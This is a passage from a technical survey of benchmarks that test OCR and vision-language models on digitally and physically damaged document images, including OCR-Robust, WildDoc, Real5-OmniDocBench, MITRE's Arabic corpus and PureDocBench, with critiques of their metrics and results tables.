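$$\mathrm{RCR}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c,s}\min\!\left(\frac{A_{c,s}}{A},1\right),\qquad \mathrm{WCR}=\frac{\min A_{c,s}}{A}$$

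$$\mathrm{CRI}=\sqrt[3]{\frac{A}{100}\cdot\mathrm{RCR}\cdot\mathrm{WCR}}$$

Relative corruption retention (RCR) is the average retention, with any value above 1 counted as 1. Worst-case retention (WCR) uses only the condition with the lowest accuracy. The Corruption Robustness Index (CRI) combines both with clean accuracy.

Take an invented model that answers 80% of questions correctly on clean images and has these accuracies on damaged ones:

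| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 76 | 72 | 68 |
| Motion blur | 78 | 76 | 72 |
| Elastic stretching | 80 | 78 | 76 |
| Colour shift | 72 | 60 | 48 |
| Snow | 82 | 78 | 74 |

Dividing each figure by 80, and counting the 82 as 1, gives 15 retentions that add up to 13.6, so the RCR is 0.907. The strongest colour shift is the worst condition, so the WCR is 48/80, or 0.60. The CRI is the cube root of 0.80 × 0.907 × 0.60, which is 0.758.

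A second model might score 70% on clean images and 63% in all 15 conditions. Its RCR and WCR would both be 0.90, and its CRI would be 0.828, well above the first model's. But the first model is more accurate in 13 of the 15 conditions and averages 72.7% on damaged images. The better choice depends on how often colour shift occurs in practice, which the index does not account for.

The index also falls when a model improves only on clean pages, although the paper presents it as a balance of capability and robustness. Multiplying clean accuracy by WCR gives the accuracy in the worst condition, so clean accuracy remains only in the denominator of RCR. If the first model improved to 90% on clean images and stayed the same on damaged ones, its CRI would fall from 0.758 to 0.729. The worst accuracy and the average accuracy on damaged images are easier to interpret.

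### Results

Cheng and colleagues report that worst-case retention averaged 0.826 on the text set and 0.676 on the chart set, although the scores in their main table average 0.828 and 0.685. Average retention differed much less, at about 0.94 and 0.91, so most of the extra fragility of charts, tables and diagrams appears in a few conditions. The paper identifies colour shift as one of the main causes. This corruption moves the red, green and blue layers of the image 3 to 5 pixels apart, as in a badly aligned colour print. At the highest level, several models lost more than 40% of their accuracy on the chart set. This is good evidence that misaligned colour disrupts chart reading, but weaker evidence that a fold or a poor scan would harm charts more than letters.

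These are the results on the chart set for six of the 18 systems. The last column multiplies clean accuracy by WCR:

| System | Clean accuracy | RCR | WCR | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.5 | 0.980 | 0.860 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8 | 0.876 | 0.717 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 78.2 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 48.8 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 61.5 | 0.941 | 0.650 | 40.0 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.5 | 0.912 | 0.738 | 40.9 |
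| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 + GPT-5.1 | 26.4 | 0.982 | 0.805 | 21.2 |

High clean accuracy does not guarantee robustness. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, had the best clean score on this set, nearly seven points above Gemini 3 Flash. But its score in its worst condition was almost 13 points below Gemini's score in its own worst condition. A larger model was not always more robust either, since the 14-billion-parameter InternVL kept more of its accuracy in the worst condition than the 38-billion version. The pipeline kept 98% of its clean accuracy on average, but its clean accuracy was only 26%, probably because a text transcript omits much of what a chart or diagram shows.

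The paper also concludes that asking a model to reason step by step improves clean accuracy but doesn't reliably improve worst-case retention. Its figures are more favourable to reasoning, with worst-case retention rising in five of the six comparisons across three models and both sets. In the exception, Qwen3-VL-8B on the chart set, retention fell from 0.632 to 0.594, but clean accuracy rose enough to lift accuracy in the worst condition from about 31% to 45%.

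### Snow and glass blur on a page

Only 52 of the 812 samples are photographs of scene text, where real snow would be plausible. Glass blur, which displaces pixels at random and then blurs the result, looks like text behind textured glass and is as rare in an office as snow. The lack of realism is deliberate, since Cheng and colleagues state that they "do not aim to simulate real-world image degradation". Zhang and colleagues aimed for realism in ExtractBench, which has recipes for office scans.

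An unrealistic corruption can still reveal a genuine weakness in a model. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of change to the images in general visual questions, most of which had nothing to do with documents. Averaged over nine models, mild glass blur lowered accuracy on one question set by 8.1 points, while a severe reduction in brightness, which looks far worse, lowered it by only 1.6. Elastic stretching and enlarging the image were among the most harmful changes. Two of the pilot's choices were therefore also harmful on other images and with mostly different models.

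Saxena and colleagues suggest that the cause is how these models divide an image into small patches. Scrambling the pixels within a patch disturbs what the model has learned to recognise, whereas darkening them leaves the shapes intact. If that is right, a crease that displaces parts of letters should do more harm than a pale stain, although neither study tested paper. Saxena and colleagues also found that mild glass blur sometimes did more harm than strong glass blur. In the OCR-Robust pilot, accuracy under glass blur rose in 6 of the 18 steps up in severity, so its severity levels are a poor measure of difficulty.

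A test chosen to separate models can show whether two models with similar clean scores respond differently to the same change, and which change exposes the difference. For example, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 score within half a point of each other on clean charts but are ten points apart in their worst conditions.

OCR-Robust can't predict how much accuracy a model will lose in use, because the selection favoured harmful corruptions. In the pilot, models lost on average 30% of their accuracy under the five chosen corruptions and 11% under the 12 that were dropped, leaving pixelation aside. Glare, moiré, low light and a slight tilt, which are common in phone photographs, were all dropped. Leaving them out makes sense for a diagnostic test, but someone deploying a model would most like to know how small their effect is.

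The final benchmark's figures are no better as forecasts. The average loss was 6% on the text set and 9% on the chart set, far below the 30% that the same corruptions caused in the pilot. Either the fixed settings are milder or the questions are less sensitive to corruption. Either way, the size of the loss depends on the design of the test, and an office's own mix of scans and photographs would give a different figure.

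### A slight tilt and the top of the leaderboard

Slight rotation had the lowest separability of all 18 candidate corruptions. Yet Reducto's *Introducing BenchBench* reports that tilting pages by 2 to 4 degrees changed the winner on 6 of 12 public benchmarks. Reducto sells one of the eight document parsers in the study. The company sampled up to 500 pages from each benchmark, ran the parsers on the upright and tilted pages, and scored the output with each benchmark's own program. The median loss from tilting was only 2.2% of the score.

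The two results are compatible because separability averages the differences between all pairs of models, including pairs far apart in accuracy, while first place depends only on the few parsers near the top. Those parsers have very close scores. On 9 of the 12 benchmarks, the gap between first and second was smaller than the median parser's loss from tilting.

Suppose parser A scores 90.0 on upright pages and parser B scores 89.2. If A retains 97.0% of its score on tilted pages and B retains 98.5%, A drops to 87.3 and B to 87.9, so B takes first place. A 1.5-percentage-point difference in retention is enough to change the order here. In the OCR-Robust pilot, slight rotation produced an average difference of 8.7 points between models, even though it separated them less than any other corruption on the list. If both parsers had retained 97%, A would have stayed ahead however small its lead,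 so a narrow lead makes a change of winner possible but not certain.

With margins this small, some winners might also change if someone reran the parsers or sampled another 500 pages. Reducto reports no repeat run on the upright pages, so we can't attribute all six changes to the tilt.

In *RankShift*, Afolabi and Lee (2026) found a similar pattern with real scans. They ranked 16 models on the digital pages of OmniDocBench and on printed and scanned copies of the same pages. Of the 120 pairs of models, 108 kept their order, for a Kendall's tau of 0.80 (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reverse order), but the leader, dots.ocr, fell to sixth place. Changing how the scoring program used the ground truth reordered more pairs than scanning did. When they matched output piece by piece against two formats of the same annotations, an average of 32% of pairs changed order.

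Reducto also scored the parsers with PAIR, a language-model judge that it wrote. The tilt changed the winner on only 2 of the 12 benchmarks under PAIR, although the median loss was larger, at 4.0%. Reducto discloses that its own parser wins most comparisons under this judge. The winner may have changed less often because the leading parser had a wider margin. The steadier results don't show that PAIR is more accurate, since a judge that always favoured the same parser would never change the winner.

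The strongest criticism of PAIR comes from *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by employees of LlamaIndex, a competitor whose parser LlamaParse was in Reducto's study. They ran the PAIR prompt with a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, on pairs of outputs that both contained errors, and the model preferred the output with the more severe error 29% of the time. They defined severity themselves and used one page for each type of error. Reducto reports that PAIR agreed with human verdicts in 84% of the comparisons where both picked a winner. On LlamaIndex's benchmark, LlamaParse comes first with 90.1 and Reducto scores 83.9, so each company's parser leads under the measure that the company designed. The 6 of 12 figure is less exposed to this conflict of interest because it comes from the benchmarks' own scoring programs and Reducto has published the tilted pages and every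 parser's output.

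## Damaging and photographing real paper: MITRE's corpus, WildDoc and Real5-OmniDocBench

Most of the corruptions described so far, including those in OCR-Robust, exist only in software. For other test sets, researchers damaged printed pages by hand and then scanned or photographed them.

### MITRE's Arabic corpus

Herceg, Huyck and colleagues (2005), in *Optimizing OCR accuracy for bi-tonal, noisy scans of degraded Arabic documents*, describe an early collection of this kind. They made it at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, with military and border-control uses in mind. They started from 206 Arabic news documents whose text they had in electronic form, and printed four copies of each on 24 kinds of paper, including graph paper, parchment and coloured construction paper. They then damaged the copies by different amounts:

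| Copy | Treatment after printing |
|---|---|
| Degree 0 | None |
| Degree 1 | An initial treatment: rubber stamp, food stain, handwritten notes, punched holes, torn edges, dog-ears, fire, highlighter, fax or photocopy |
| Degree 2 | An initial treatment, then soil |
| Degree 3 | An initial treatment, soil, then wrinkles and folds |

To make dog-ears, the team put sheets inside textbooks and tossed the books in a backpack. To soil the sheets, they laid each one face down in wet garden soil until a thin film covered the text, then let it dry and brushed it off. They wrinkled sheets by crushing them in one hand up to three times.

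The degrees resemble severity levels, but every folded sheet is also dirty, so the corpus can't show how much harm folding does by itself. Each degree also uses a fresh copy, so the food stain on a degree 3 sheet isn't the same as the one on its degree 1 counterpart.

Herceg and colleagues scanned the sheets at 300 dots per inch in pure black and white, which keeps files small. The scanner set its brightness threshold automatically, but in a batch it seemed to set the threshold once and reuse it for all the following pages, so the team scanned each document separately. The finished corpus has 1,352 page images.

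At these default settings, the Arabic OCR program Sakhr Automatic Reader scored 0 on 16 of the 29 documents for which the paper gives results. Adjusting the scanner's software raised the scores on ten of those 16 to between 20% and 86%, with a soiled, grey-shaded page reaching 86%. The two most useful settings were brightness and dropout colour, which makes the scanner ignore a chosen colour so that, for example, blue paper comes out white. The team found the right brightness by rescanning a page until white pixels appeared inside the letters, then keeping the last scan in which the letters were solid.

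A program that scored 0 may still have read some characters correctly, because the scoring tool subtracted errors from correct characters, and Herceg and colleagues counted negative results and crashes as 0. They also tuned each page's brightness by eye, so the gains show what a patient operator can recover rather than what an office would get from one fixed setting.

Cleaning up a page image didn't always help OCR. A strong gamma correction, which changes the brightness of the mid-tones, almost removed food stains and burns but hollowed out the letters, and OCR results were poor. Software that removed graph-paper lines also destroyed the letters those lines crossed. On some stamped pages, the OCR program straightened the image using the slant of the rubber stamp instead of the text.

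Current document models accept colour images, so they avoid much of this trouble with thresholds, and the 2005 scores are a poor guide to their performance. But the experiment shows that a physical test measures the effects of damage and capture together. Much of the loss on these pages came from the scanner's conversion to black and white, since the same dirty sheets became readable at another setting. A physical test set therefore needs a record of both the damage and the capture settings.

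### WildDoc: four photographs of each document

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *WildDoc*, used photographs to test question answering. Most of the team worked at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. They took documents from three existing test sets: DocVQA, which consists of scanned documents, ChartQA and TableVQA-Bench. After printing and trimming the pages, they photographed them with a variety of devices, following set combinations of five factors:

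- environment, either indoors or outdoors
- illumination, from bright to dark, with or without a flash
- viewing angle
- distortion of the paper, including creases, wrinkles and bends
- effects such as shadow, overexposure and blur

Some of the images are photographs of screens instead of paper. The set has more than 12,000 images, with each document photographed four times under different conditions. Taking the photographs cost about $5,000 over two months, and checking them cost another $500. That is less than 50 cents an image, compared with $10 a pair for ShabbyReal.

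The inspectors sent back any photograph from which a person could not answer the questions. Wang and colleagues then tested people on 1,000 questions from the DocVQA part, and the participants answered 98.1% correctly from the original scans and 97.2% from the photographs. This check, which most of the simulated tests lack, is valuable because it shows that the photographs had lost very little of the information a reader needs.

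The models lost much more. The table gives each model's score on the original test set and on the photographs, for a selection of the 20 models:

| Model | DocVQA | ChartQA | TableVQA | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-pro | 96.9 → 77.3 | 89.1 → 79.5 | 82.6 → 64.6 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.5 → 80.3 | 89.5 → 66.5 | 83.2 → 64.8 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.4 → 81.0 | 81.3 → 30.6 | 80.0 → 67.3 | 45.2 |
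| InternVL2.5-78B | 95.4 → 69.5 | 88.3 → 43.8 | 76.8 → 45.8 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 → 63.2 | 86.7 → 30.3 | 75.7 → 54.4 | 29.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 → 54.3 | 90.8 → 37.1 | 82.1 → 45.1 | 25.5 |

InternVL2.5-78B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the same on the original DocVQA but 15 points apart on the photographs, so a buyer who compared only the clean scores would have missed the difference.

The DocVQA figures are average normalised Levenshtein similarity (ANLS). Each answer scores one minus its normalised edit distance from the correct answer, or 0 if that distance is 0.5 or more. Like edit distance, ANLS penalises wrong digits only lightly.

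The chart results need more caution. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 51 points on charts but only 11 on documents, while Doubao lost 10 on charts. Wang and colleagues define accuracy as an exact match, whereas ChartQA's usual scoring accepts numbers within 5% of the correct value. If the original scores used that margin and the new ones did not, some of the drop comes from the scoring rather than the photographs.

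### The consistency score

Wang and colleagues count a question as consistently answered only if the model gets it right in all four photographs. If $c_{ij}$ is 1 when the answer to question $i$ is correct in photograph $j$ and 0 otherwise, then over $N$ questions

$$\mathrm{Consistency}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_{i1}c_{i2}c_{i3}c_{i4}$$

If errors occurred at random, a model with 80% accuracy would answer only 41% of questions (0.8⁴) correctly in all four photographs. Doubao had 79.5% accuracy on the charts, but its consistency, the share of questions it answered correctly in all four photographs, was 66.6%. Its errors therefore clustered on particular questions, some of which it got wrong in several photographs.

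On the project's website, Wang and colleagues recommend consistency for comparing models. This measure suits a user who can't choose the lighting, but it doesn't isolate the effect of damage. If a model gets a question wrong on the clean page, it will usually fail the consistency test on that question too, so it can score low without being fragile. Counting only the questions that the model answers correctly on the original would separate fragility from errors it already makes on clean pages.

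A breakdown by condition suggests that bent paper does more harm than a photographed screen. The figures are points lost relative to the originals:

| Condition | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Photographed screen | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| Angled view | 17.6 | 28.3 |
| Creases | 19.2 | 33.8 |
| Bends | 20.9 | 34.7 |
| Wrinkles | 21.1 | 34.1 |

These losses overlap, because a creased page might also have been photographed outdoors, at an angle and in shadow. The 19 points that Qwen lost on creased pages therefore include the effect of any other conditions in those photographs. Photographing a screen adds moiré, but a screen is flat, so the text isn't distorted as it is on bent or creased paper.

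Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DocIntent*, ran newer models on WildDoc. Gemini-3.1-Pro averaged 83.0 across the three parts, with a consistency of 75.5. GPT-5.2 averaged 62.9 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 57.5, with consistencies of 38.7 and 30.5. The paper gives no scores on the original pages, so the size of the fall is unknown. Gemini was again weakest on the charts, where it averaged 66.7 but still answered 59.6% of the questions correctly in all four photographs. Its errors therefore tended to be on the same questions in every photograph, which suggests that the questions or the scoring caused some of the difficulty, as well as the images.

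These newer figures may come from a sample of the questions. Almost all the consistency scores for the newer models are multiples of 0.4, as they would be if each part had 250 questions. Sampling would also explain why GPT-4o's average is 51.6 here but 49.3 in the original study. With 250 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about six points.

DocIntent mainly tested whether repairing a photograph before reading it helps. Running all five restoration tools (for blur, warping, moiré, shadow and uneven appearance) on every image lowered Gemini's average from 83.0 to about 79. When Gemini chose a tool only for questions it could not otherwise answer, and discarded any result that made the relevant text harder to read, its average rose to 84.3. The restoration tools could distort or blur the text, much as the MITRE team's clean-up settings had hollowed out letters two decades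 earlier.

### Real5-OmniDocBench: 1,355 pages captured five times

Cui and colleagues, most of whom work at Baidu, state that WildDoc lacks a one-to-one correspondence with digital originals, and give this as a reason for building a new benchmark. Going by WildDoc's own description, this is wrong, because Wang and colleagues printed existing test pages, reused their questions and reported the scores on the originals beside the new ones. A fairer criticism is that WildDoc's DocVQA originals are scans, not pristine files, and that its photographs vary several conditions at once. WildDoc also has only answers to questions, with no ground truth for full transcription.

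Real5-OmniDocBench reproduces all 1,355 pages of version 1.5 of OmniDocBench once in each of five scenarios, making 6,775 images. Cui and colleagues printed the pages in colour on a Canon office machine at 1,200 dots per inch, choosing A4 or A3 to suit the size of the digital page. The same machine made the scans. For the other scenarios, they used phones from Apple, Xiaomi and OPPO. Each scenario contains five conditions:

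| Scenario | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Scanning | Standard, low quality (printed and scanned repeatedly), slanted, stapled, bound |
| Warping | Folded along the centre, rolled into a cylinder, crumpled, bent at the corner, curved like a book |
| Screen photography | Office monitor, professional display, laptop, tablet, phone |
| Illumination | Low light, shadow, colour cast, flash, refraction through a transparent material |
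| Skew | Tilted forwards or back, tilted sideways, rotated, several at once, extreme tilt |

Each page appears only once in a scenario. If the team divided the pages evenly, about 271 have a fold down the middle and another 271 are crumpled. The paper doesn't give the division or any separate scores, so readers can't tell whether folds or crumpling do more harm. *WarpDoc*, a set for testing software that flattens pages, has a category for folds, but the OCR test that *Cascaded Robust Rectification for Arbitrary Document Images* (2025) describes uses only 20 pages from it.

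The scenarios are not fully separate, although Cui and colleagues present them as separate factors that allow a causal analysis. A warped page in this set is also a phone photograph, so comparing the warped pages with the scans measures the combined effect of the warping and of the phone's lens, sensor and lower resolution. Comparing them with the unevenly lit pages, which are also phone photographs, would at least keep the type of device similar.

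### What the audit removed

To check the images, the team ran several VLMs on all of them and flagged those on which every model failed badly. People then inspected the full set three times. They confirmed that each image showed the right page, looked for cut-off or covered text, and turned sideways or upside-down images upright. They retook unusable images, such as those with text too blurred to read, but accepted ordinary loss of sharpness, moiré and slight noise.

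Retaking unreadable images is sound, but it means the scores apply to complete, upright and legible photographs. If an office received similar photographs, but 5% were unreadable and scored 0, a model with 93.2 on Real5 would average about 88.5. It might score even lower if it has trouble with sideways pages, which the audit straightened.

Using models to pick out suspect images has also probably removed some of the hardest ones from the set. An image that every model fails on is checked again and perhaps retaken, but if just one model succeeds, the image may go unnoticed. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Cui and colleagues did not measure how well people read the final set, so it is unclear how much of any model's remaining error is due to text that nobody could read.

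### Results by scenario

The scores are OmniDocBench's usual average for text, tables and formulas. These are ten of the 20 systems in the paper:

| System | Scanning | Warping | Screen | Illumination | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PP-StructureV3 | 84.68 | 59.34 | 66.89 | 73.38 | 37.98 |
| Marker-1.8.2 | 70.27 | 58.98 | 63.65 | 66.31 | 41.27 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | 89.59 | 66.53 | 71.65 | 76.02 | 61.28 |
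| GPT-5.2 | 84.43 | 76.26 | 76.75 | 80.88 | 75.00 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 92.11 | 85.97 | 82.54 | 89.61 | 77.47 |
| GLM-OCR | 92.67 | 90.68 | 91.75 | 91.12 | 85.39 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 89.43 | 89.99 | 89.27 | 89.27 | 86.56 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 89.47 | 88.90 | 88.86 | 89.53 | 89.45 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 93.43 | 91.25 | 91.76 | 92.16 | 91.66 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 94.74 | 92.48 | 92.78 | 93.28 | 92.66 |

The paper gives no scores for the clean digital pages, so the baseline has to be the scans, some of which are slanted, stapled or poor. The systems differ most on skewed pages. PP-StructureV3, a multi-stage pipeline, keeps only 45% of its scanning score there. Its text edit distance rises from 0.094 to 0.557, and its table score (TEDS) falls from 79 to 25. Gemini-3 Pro stays within 0.7 points across all five scenarios.

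Small differences in score mean little here. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 1.6 points higher on warped pages than on scans (87.77 against 86.19), though warping surely doesn't make a page easier to read. The paper reports no repeated runs that would show how much the scores vary by chance.

Cui and colleagues blame the pipelines' failures on rule-based layout analysis and recommend end-to-end systems, but their results only partly support this. DeepSeek-OCR 2, a single network without a separate layout detector, loses 28 points between scanning and skew, while PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, which has one, loses less than two. *RT-DocLayout* (2026), which presents that detector, reports that systems using ordinary boxes lose more on warped and skewed pages. An upright box around a tilted column also includes parts of neighbouring columns, so the recogniser receives text that belongs elsewhere. A pipeline can avoid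 this by using a detector that follows the region's actual shape.

The paper also concludes that small specialised models consistently beat much larger general ones, but only three of the 12 specialised models (GLM-OCR and two versions of PaddleOCR-VL) beat Gemini-3 Pro's average of 89.24.

Baidu's PaddlePaddle team made the benchmark and also built both the top scorer, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, and the worst performer on skewed pages, PP-StructureV3, so it didn't hide its own failures. Still, developers who know which distortions a test contains can train on similar ones, perhaps with the same kinds of phone. Cui and colleagues credit PaddleOCR-VL-1.6's results under difficult light to training data with varied lighting.

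### A second set of photographs of the same pages

A competing model from Xiaomi has since taken the lead on Real5. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) reports that it averages 95.24, about two points above PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, with its largest lead on warped pages.

The same model scores only 87.94 on Wild-OmniDocBench, another physical reproduction of OmniDocBench. *Towards Real-World Document Parsing via Realistic Scene Synthesis and Document-Aware Training* (2026) describes how the benchmark's makers folded, bent and crumpled printed pages, photographed them in directional, uneven and low light, and also photographed pages on screens. Xiaomi's model comes second to the model in *TeleOCR* (2026), which scores 88.53.

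Real5 and Wild-OmniDocBench both consist of photographs of real paper and screens, made from the same source pages, yet one model's scores on them differ by more than seven points. The choice of phones, angles, lighting and retakes evidently matters a great deal, so a simulation can't be judged against a single figure for accuracy on real damage. A simulator that predicted Real5 scores perfectly would overestimate this model's Wild-OmniDocBench score by more than seven points. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 leads the other systems in Real5 but ranks differently on PureDocBench, so its lead doesn't carry over to every set of damaged pages.

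DocPTBench and MDPBench also include photographed pages. DocPTBench covers translation as well as parsing, though Cui and colleagues object that it uses only a sample of pages and doesn't separate the causes of error. MDPBench has pages in many languages.

### Pages damaged by age or accident

In all these tests, someone damaged the paper on purpose and had a clean file to score against. A letter that spent a century in a damp cellar has no clean file, so people have to produce its ground truth from the damaged page.

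The largest effort of this kind was IMPACT, an EU-funded project. *The IMPACT Dataset of Historical Document Images* (Papadopoulos, Pletschacher and colleagues, 2013) describes more than 600,000 page images from ten libraries, about 45,000 of which have ground truth for layout, reading order and text. The libraries picked pages by hand, rather than at random, to represent their holdings and scanning plans.

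Outside companies did the transcription. They could correct the output of an OCR engine or type everything from scratch, which was the only workable method for some very old or poor pages. They copied what was on the page, including obsolete letters such as the long s, and entered a replacement character wherever they could not read a letter. A program then checked the files against formal rules, and the libraries checked the text. The target was 99.95% word accuracy, or one wrong word in 2,000.

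OCR-D's *Data* describes a German corpus of pages printed between 1500 and 1900, for which people corrected OCR output. KB Lab's *Historical newspapers OCR ground-truth* covers 2,000 newspaper pages from the National Library of the Netherlands, with a target of 99.95% or 99.5% correct characters, depending on the source. At 99.5%, a page of 5,000 characters can contain 25 mistakes, so the set can't reliably rank two models that both make fewer errors than that. Starting from OCR output is also risky on damaged pages, because a tired corrector may accept a plausible guess where the ink is illegible.

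For *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026), three experts instead transcribed 100 archival pages by hand, following shared guidelines. This gives more control but covers few pages.

Some of this older material has been used to test newer models. *BHL OCR Leaderboard* uses 2,165 IMPACT pages from six natural-history volumes. It scores each transcript once with the long s preserved and once with it modernised, so that a model doesn't lose marks for updating the spelling. The margins of error are wide because the pages come from only six books. The models differ most on blank and nearly empty pages, where some that read dense text well invent large amounts of text. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of Uruguayan archives, warns that a VLM can use its knowledge of language to fill in text it can't see, which raises its scores on clean modern pages but is a liability on badly degraded historical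 ones.

*Churro* (2025) covers a much wider range, with 99,491 pages from 155 collections. Its small model, trained on these pages, scored 82.3% on printed pages and 70.1% on handwritten ones. These scores don't isolate the effect of damage, because old pages also have unfamiliar letters, spellings and languages. *WildHandBench* (2026) adds a human baseline for its 500 handwritten pages, some from archives, which helps show when the handwriting itself is hard to read.

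To measure the effect of damage alone, researchers need damaged and clean versions of the same page. Hartley and Crumpton made clean counterparts for the Los Alamos pages by typesetting the corrected text. For printed books and newspapers, it may be better to find an undamaged copy of the same edition in another library. The type and wording would be identical, so most of the difference in score would come from the condition of the copy and the scanning. This usually wouldn't work for handwritten letters, because most have no second copy.

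### Water-damaged pages

No public test set of water-damaged pages appears to exist. The nearest thing is an account of one customer's journal on the website of Handwriting to Text, a company that sells transcription software. It says that water damages strokes and makes the gaps between words hard to see, but an advertisement about a single journal can't show how often models fail.

Archival collections must contain many pages that have been wet, but those pages are hard to find. For example, OCR-D's *Guidelines for the Ground Truth Transcription* provide a single label for damage, dirt, stains and noise. A researcher who used it to find damaged regions would still have to check each one for water damage.

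The MITRE team considered water damage, but early tests showed that their inkjet print would not bleed under the treatments they planned. Their corpus therefore has pages pressed into wet soil but no running ink. How much water damages text depends heavily on the ink. Laser-printed pages would buckle and show tide lines, but their text would stay almost intact, so a model could do well on them and still fail on a letter written with a fountain pen.

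Judging by what WildDoc cost, a small test set of water-damaged pages would not be expensive to make. A team could print a few hundred OmniDocBench pages with an ink that runs, copy some of them out by hand, wet each sheet with a measured amount of water, and scan it before and after. The dry scan would be the matched version, so any further loss would come from the water and not from the printer or scanner. Developers of simulators could also check their work against the set, since simulated water damage is incomplete.

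## PureDocBench: the same pages clean, digitally damaged and recaptured

PureDocBench has 1,475 pages, each in a Clean, a Digital (simulated damage) and a Real (physically recaptured) version with one shared ground truth. Testers can therefore check whether simulated and real damage to the same pages lead to the same conclusion about a model. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* reports the results of 58 models on these 4,425 images. Real5-OmniDocBench and OCR-Robust don't allow this comparison, because the first has only physical captures and the second only simulated damage. DocPTBench combined the two kinds of damage earlier, but its makers photographed only 100 of its 981 pages.

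### The three versions

The pages cover ten domains, from academic papers and invoices to medical records and certificates, mostly in Chinese and English. Because they are newly generated, they are unlikely to be in any model's training data. They contain little handwriting, and few look like old books. About a third are more than twice as tall as they are wide, whereas the ratio for an A4 sheet is 1.4.

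The Clean version has no damage. For the Digital version, a program applied one of ten scenes to each page:

- an aged archive page
- a scan from a bound book
- a copy of a copy
- a fax or thermal print
- a poor printout
- ink bleed
- heavy compression
- uneven lighting
- geometric distortion
- a mixture of noise and blur

Each scene covers 147 or 148 pages and combines several effects. The developers call the strength, 0.6, moderate.

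The Real version came by one of four routes:

- a phone photograph of a printed page
- a phone photograph of a photocopy
- a photograph of a screen
- a screenshot compressed by social media

Some of the printed sheets were flat and others were creased or bent, and the lighting included flash, shadow and low light. The screenshots were never printed or photographed, so "Real" is a slightly misleading name for them. A program can reproduce their kind of damage exactly.

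### Losses and leaders

Averaged over the 58 models, the score was 3.34 points lower on Digital than on Clean, and 11.61 points lower on Real. The score is the usual average for text, formulas and tables, out of 100. The losses differed by kind of model:

| Kind of model | Models | Average on Clean | Loss on Digital | Loss on Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-stage pipelines | 13 | 67.3 | 5.17 | 14.23 |
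| End-to-end OCR models | 19 | 68.9 | 4.14 | 12.99 |
| General VLMs | 26 | 69.6 | 1.84 | 9.30 |

General VLMs lost least in both cases, and since the three groups started at about the same level, lower starting scores don't explain the difference. But the simulated damage makes VLMs look more robust than they are. Their average loss on Real was five times their loss on Digital, while for pipelines it was less than three times. A tester with only the Digital pages would conclude that damage lowers a VLM's score by only about two points.

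The leading model is different in each version. The table gives scores, with the rank among the 58 models in brackets:

| Model | Clean | Digital | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | 87.16 (1) | 79.40 (2) | 69.08 (8) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 83.04 (2) | 81.03 (1) | 74.99 (3) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.99 (3) | 72.94 (13) | 75.27 (2) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 79.97 (6) | 79.11 (3) | 75.73 (1) |
| WeVisDoc-4B | 79.59 (7) | 77.99 (5) | 69.14 (7) |
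| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.04 (32) | 69.28 (26) | 71.98 (5) |
| GLM-OCR | 68.65 (36) | 63.06 (39) | 58.31 (33) |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 64.46 (44) | 59.29 (43) | 54.24 (39) |

TeleOCR, a pipeline, leads on Clean by four points but loses 18 points on Real, the recaptured pages, where it scores 6.7 points below the best model. GLM-5.3-Flash, which leads on Digital, is only 0.7 points below the best model on Real. In this case, scores on simulated damage were a useful guide to choosing a model for recaptured pages.

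Two of the VLMs have odd results. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored about two points higher on Real than on Clean. On the academic pages the difference was nine points, mostly from tables. Recapturing a page can't make its tables easier to read, so something else must have lowered the Clean score, such as the output format or chance variation between runs. Claude Opus 5 lost 10.05 points on Digital, more than any other model, but only 7.72 on Real. Perhaps some of the simulated effects are especially hard for it, or perhaps something went wrong in that run. The published table has only one score for each model on each version of the pages, which isn't enough to tell which explanations are right.

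### Do simulated losses predict real ones?

The published scores are enough to calculate how well the two kinds of damage agree. Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of the same models:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0, and reversed rankings give −1.

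Across all 58 models, the correlation between Digital and Real scores is 0.95, which mainly shows that models that read clean pages well usually read damaged ones well too. It isn't strong support for simulation, because the correlation between Clean and Real is already 0.91, so the clean pages predict the ranking on Real almost as well. Clean scores range from 33 to 87, and an average loss of 3 or even 12 points can't do much to reorder models that far apart.

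Comparing losses is a stricter test because subtracting each model's Clean score leaves only the effect of the damage, which the simulation is supposed to reproduce. The correlation between losses on Digital and Real is 0.64.

For example, GLM-OCR lost 5.59 points on Digital and WeVisDoc-4B lost 1.60, which made GLM-OCR look three and a half times as fragile. On Real, they lost nearly the same amount, 10.34 and 10.45. Multiplying their Digital losses by the average ratio of real to simulated losses, about 3.5, would have predicted a loss of 19.4 points for GLM-OCR and 5.6 for WeVisDoc-4B. The first forecast is about nine points too high and the second about five too low.

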